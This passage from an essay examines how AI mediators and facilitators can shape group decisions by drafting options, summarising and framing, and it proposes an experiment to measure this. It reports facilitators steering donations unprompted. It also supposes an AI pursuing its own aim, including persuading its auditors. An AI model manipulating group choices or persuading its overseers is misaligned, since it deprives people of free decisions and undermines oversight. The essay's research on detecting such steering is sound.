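5. The members rank these statements and criticise the winner. The machine drafts revised statements from the criticisms, and the members rank those too.

One member of each group also wrote a statement as a human mediator, and the group preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. The human mediators were paid for success but were not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight points after a session with the machine, but did not change among people who only read each other's opinions. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) later attributed most of the machine's success to the simulated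 election in steps 3 and 4, and so to knowing the members' preferences more than to writing well.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, blocks one of Riker's devices because adding a near-copy of an option can't split its vote. The noodle lover could not have won by pointing out a second pizzeria. The rule also picks the Condorcet winner if the list contains one, but it can only choose from the list. With the 100 voters in the preemption example, it would select the federal minimum. If the model never drafted a statement proposing a federal minimum, the rule would select national rules only.

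The two papers give this division of labour:

| Decision | Who made it in the 2024 experiments |
|---|---|
| The question | A language model drafted it and researchers vetted it |
| The candidate statements | The generative model |
| The statements the group saw | The voting rule, using predicted rankings |
| The winner among those | The group members |
| The revised statements | The generative model, using members' criticisms |

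Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they had done nothing to make the candidates representative except prevent the model from suggesting exactly the same one twice. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which developed the system, so this is a frank admission about its most powerful step.

The criticisms are a partial remedy because a member can object that an option is missing. Dissenters made up 29% of the groups on average, and the criticisms raised their weight from 29% in the first statements to 36% in the revised ones. But the researchers measured this weight by placing each text on a line from agreement to disagreement with the question, a method that can detect a statement leaning to one side but not whether both sides were arguing about the wrong thing.

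Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier to enter the country through the asylum system rose from a 39% minority to a 51% majority. To check for steering, they tested whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the statements they saw leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is some reassurance, but with about 125 observations they could have missed a modest effect. Every group also answered the same nine questions, so the study doesn't show how a different question would have changed the result.

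### Statements with a guarantee

Fish and colleagues wanted to protect participants from bad lists by proof. Their procedure summarises a large set of opinions in a few statements. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should speak for 20 people:

1. The model looks for a statement that 20 people would rate as highly as possible.
2. The procedure assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it and sets them aside.
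3. It repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on.

The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, prevents the list from ignoring a large group that agrees on a statement. Suppose 20 or more people, enough to deserve a statement, would all rate some statement 5 or higher, but each of them rates their assigned statement below 5. Fish and colleagues prove that their procedure never allows this, at any rating level. Their proof covers every possible statement, including those nobody has written, so a popular option can't be left out in the way the federal minimum was.

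The proof assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts every rating correctly, which no real model does. In the abortion pilot, the researchers showed the five statements to a new sample of 100 people and matched 20 to each. Of these, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", although the matching favoured a high figure because it maximised the average rating. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for five statements, the figure was 78. The procedure's advantage was clearer in a search for ignored groups, which covered only the ten statements on the two lists. The largest group with a complaint had five people under the procedure and nine under the simple request, both below the 20 needed for a violation.

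Even a perfect model would be able to choose among statements that satisfy the guarantee. Suppose 20 people want to keep a library open, and all of them would give the top rating both to "keep the library open for the children who use it" and to "keep the library open, even if taxes rise". Either statement satisfies the guarantee, but the model's choice between them determines whether a council that reads it will discuss children or taxes. The organisers also choose the survey questions and the number of statements, and the guarantee covers neither.

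How much space to give each view is another choice. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), considers a list with one statement for each of two opposing views. If one view is much more common, giving both equal space misleads the reader, so its guarantee ties each view's share of the space to the share of people who hold it.

Fish and colleagues recommend a check for important decisions, in which participants also vote on each other's statements. If one of these statements reveals an ignored group, the organisers reject the list. This would catch a missing option as long as one participant thought of it.

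### Evidence of steering

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, looked for such effects in live discussion. They put 879 people in groups of three. Each group held three five-minute discussions, each about how to divide real money among three different charities, and $7,200 was donated in total. In the first study, a different AI model facilitated each of a group's discussions. In the second, an AI system facilitated two of the three, and the other had no facilitator. Facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they moved the share going to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and they reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator had steered them.

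This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring heresthetic by an AI system. The options were fixed and the facilitators were not told to favour any charity, so any influence came from what they brought up, summarised or left out. But the analysis was exploratory, and with nine charities and several kinds of facilitator, some sizeable shifts would turn up by chance. The facilitators may also have simply persuaded participants rather than restructured their choice.

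An AI that openly argued against the majority had less success. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior, made two business decisions. In some groups an AI system posted counterarguments to the emerging consensus, and in others it passed on the junior member's views. The groups followed the seniors 80% of the time. Neither intervention measurably changed that, but with three conditions and so few groups, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The seniors also discounted messages they thought were machine-written.

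People may be less guarded when an AI system is just another member of the group. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents with no special role took part in repeated group interaction. Under some conditions, the groups agreed strongly on wording that was more abstract and less informative, and people resisted the AI's expressions less. If a group starts discussing "balanced oversight" instead of who inspects the factory, members may not notice that they disagree about inspections.

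Summaries are a less visible way to set an agenda, because officials who receive 3,000 comments will probably read only the summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions about ten questions and found that they under-represented minority views and that the order of the comments affected the results. A specially trained model scored the summaries, and its correlation with human judgments was about 0.48, which was better than the alternatives but only moderate. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) raises the same concern about debates, where a model may leave out speakers because of when they spoke, and cites earlier work in which smaller models favoured left-of-centre opinions when summarising social media.

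### Whose strategy is it?

These results concern three different actors, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

A campaign could use an AI model to choose which issue to raise with each cross-pressured voter. Hackenburg and colleagues provide strong evidence that such a tool can persuade, and they cite reports that campaigns already use AI to text with voters. There is little evidence on whether it can restructure a choice. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), coordinated AI agents shifted the beliefs of a population by 12.5% to 33.2%, but the population was also simulated, and the agents did so by arguing for the minority's side.

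Developers structure choices whether or not they intend to. The makers of the Habermas Machine, for example, trained it to seek broad endorsement. Critics cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argue that the training target, the data and the voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for, and one of them, Volpe, doubts that consensus should be the goal. Hackenburg and colleagues add that suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for, which would matter even if every campaign had the same model. The evidence here is the strongest of the three. Off-the-shelf models neglected minorities in their summaries, while the Habermas Machine, with different training and a voting rule, gave them at least their share.

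A system might also restructure a choice for an aim of its own. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that such a system could use persuasion on the people who audit it, but neither they nor the other researchers discussed here tested this. Parisi's facilitators moved money without being told to, but we would also expect that from a bias in training. If the rules changed, a biased system would still favour the same charity, while a system with a goal would change its tactics. Nobody has looked for such a change in tactics.

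### Three obstacles

Rival systems could expose a loaded question. Anyone can paste a poll into a chatbot and ask which options it leaves out, and a journalist could easily have spotted the missing federal minimum this way. This is plausible but untested, and it only works if the public has a second system to consult. A council with one official mediator has no rival system to check it, and two systems trained on similar data may overlook the same option. People also can't be relied on to notice a problem unaided. In Hackenburg's experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up.

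Computation is another possible barrier. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1992), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, imagined a chair who knows every vote and wants a favourite to win. If the option with the most first choices wins, choosing which extra options to add is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. A computer that checks a million combinations a second could try every combination of 20 possible additions in about one second, but would need more than 36,000 years for 60.

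This protects voters less than it seems to. The result concerns the hardest cases, and a manipulator needs only an easy one. Real agendas are also short, and Riker's herestheticians worked with three or four options. Most importantly, the difficulty depends on the rule and the type of control. If the winner must beat every rival head to head, adding options can never turn a loser into a winner, but the chair can easily make a favourite win by removing every option that beats it. A model that drafts the candidate list for the Habermas Machine could do the same.

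Limited attention is the most serious obstacle for campaigns. Hackenburg's participants were paid to chat for a median of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a stranger that much time. *Habermolt* (2026) also identifies human attention as the limit on AI-mediated deliberation, because people still have to read, write and come back. But a manipulator who leaves something out doesn't need the audience's attention, and is less likely to be caught without it. *Habermolt* proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. They would save people much of this work, but would also give them fewer chances to notice what has been left out.

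### How to measure heresthetic skill

A direct test would let a strategist restructure a group's choice without arguing or supplying new facts. Groups of five could privately rank four ways of spending a real donation and state their positions on the issues involved. The strategist would then receive a secret target option that would lose under the normal procedure, and could make one move: add an option, change the order of the votes, or choose a one-sentence title for the decision. The test would measure how often the target won, compared with groups that had a neutral agenda.

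Researchers could compare an AI system, as a strategist, with experienced parliamentary staff and with moves chosen at random. Members would rank all the options before and after the vote. If the strategist's target option won and the rankings had not changed, the strategist would have won by changing the structure of the vote. If the rankings changed but the members' positions on each issue did not, the proposal's title would have changed how much weight they gave each issue. If their positions changed, the title would have persuaded them.

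Some variations on the experiment would answer the questions left open above. Giving some strategists the members' true rankings and others only their written opinions would measure how much accurate prediction of preferences helps. Adding a second strategist with a different target, or letting members propose options, would show how well opponents can resist. Running an AI system without a target would show its habits, and changing the voting rule partway through would test whether it was pursuing a goal of its own.

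The experiment is a feasible size. If the target won in 20% of groups with a neutral agenda and 35% with a strategist, researchers would need about 140 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Parisi and colleagues had 225 groups in their second study alone.
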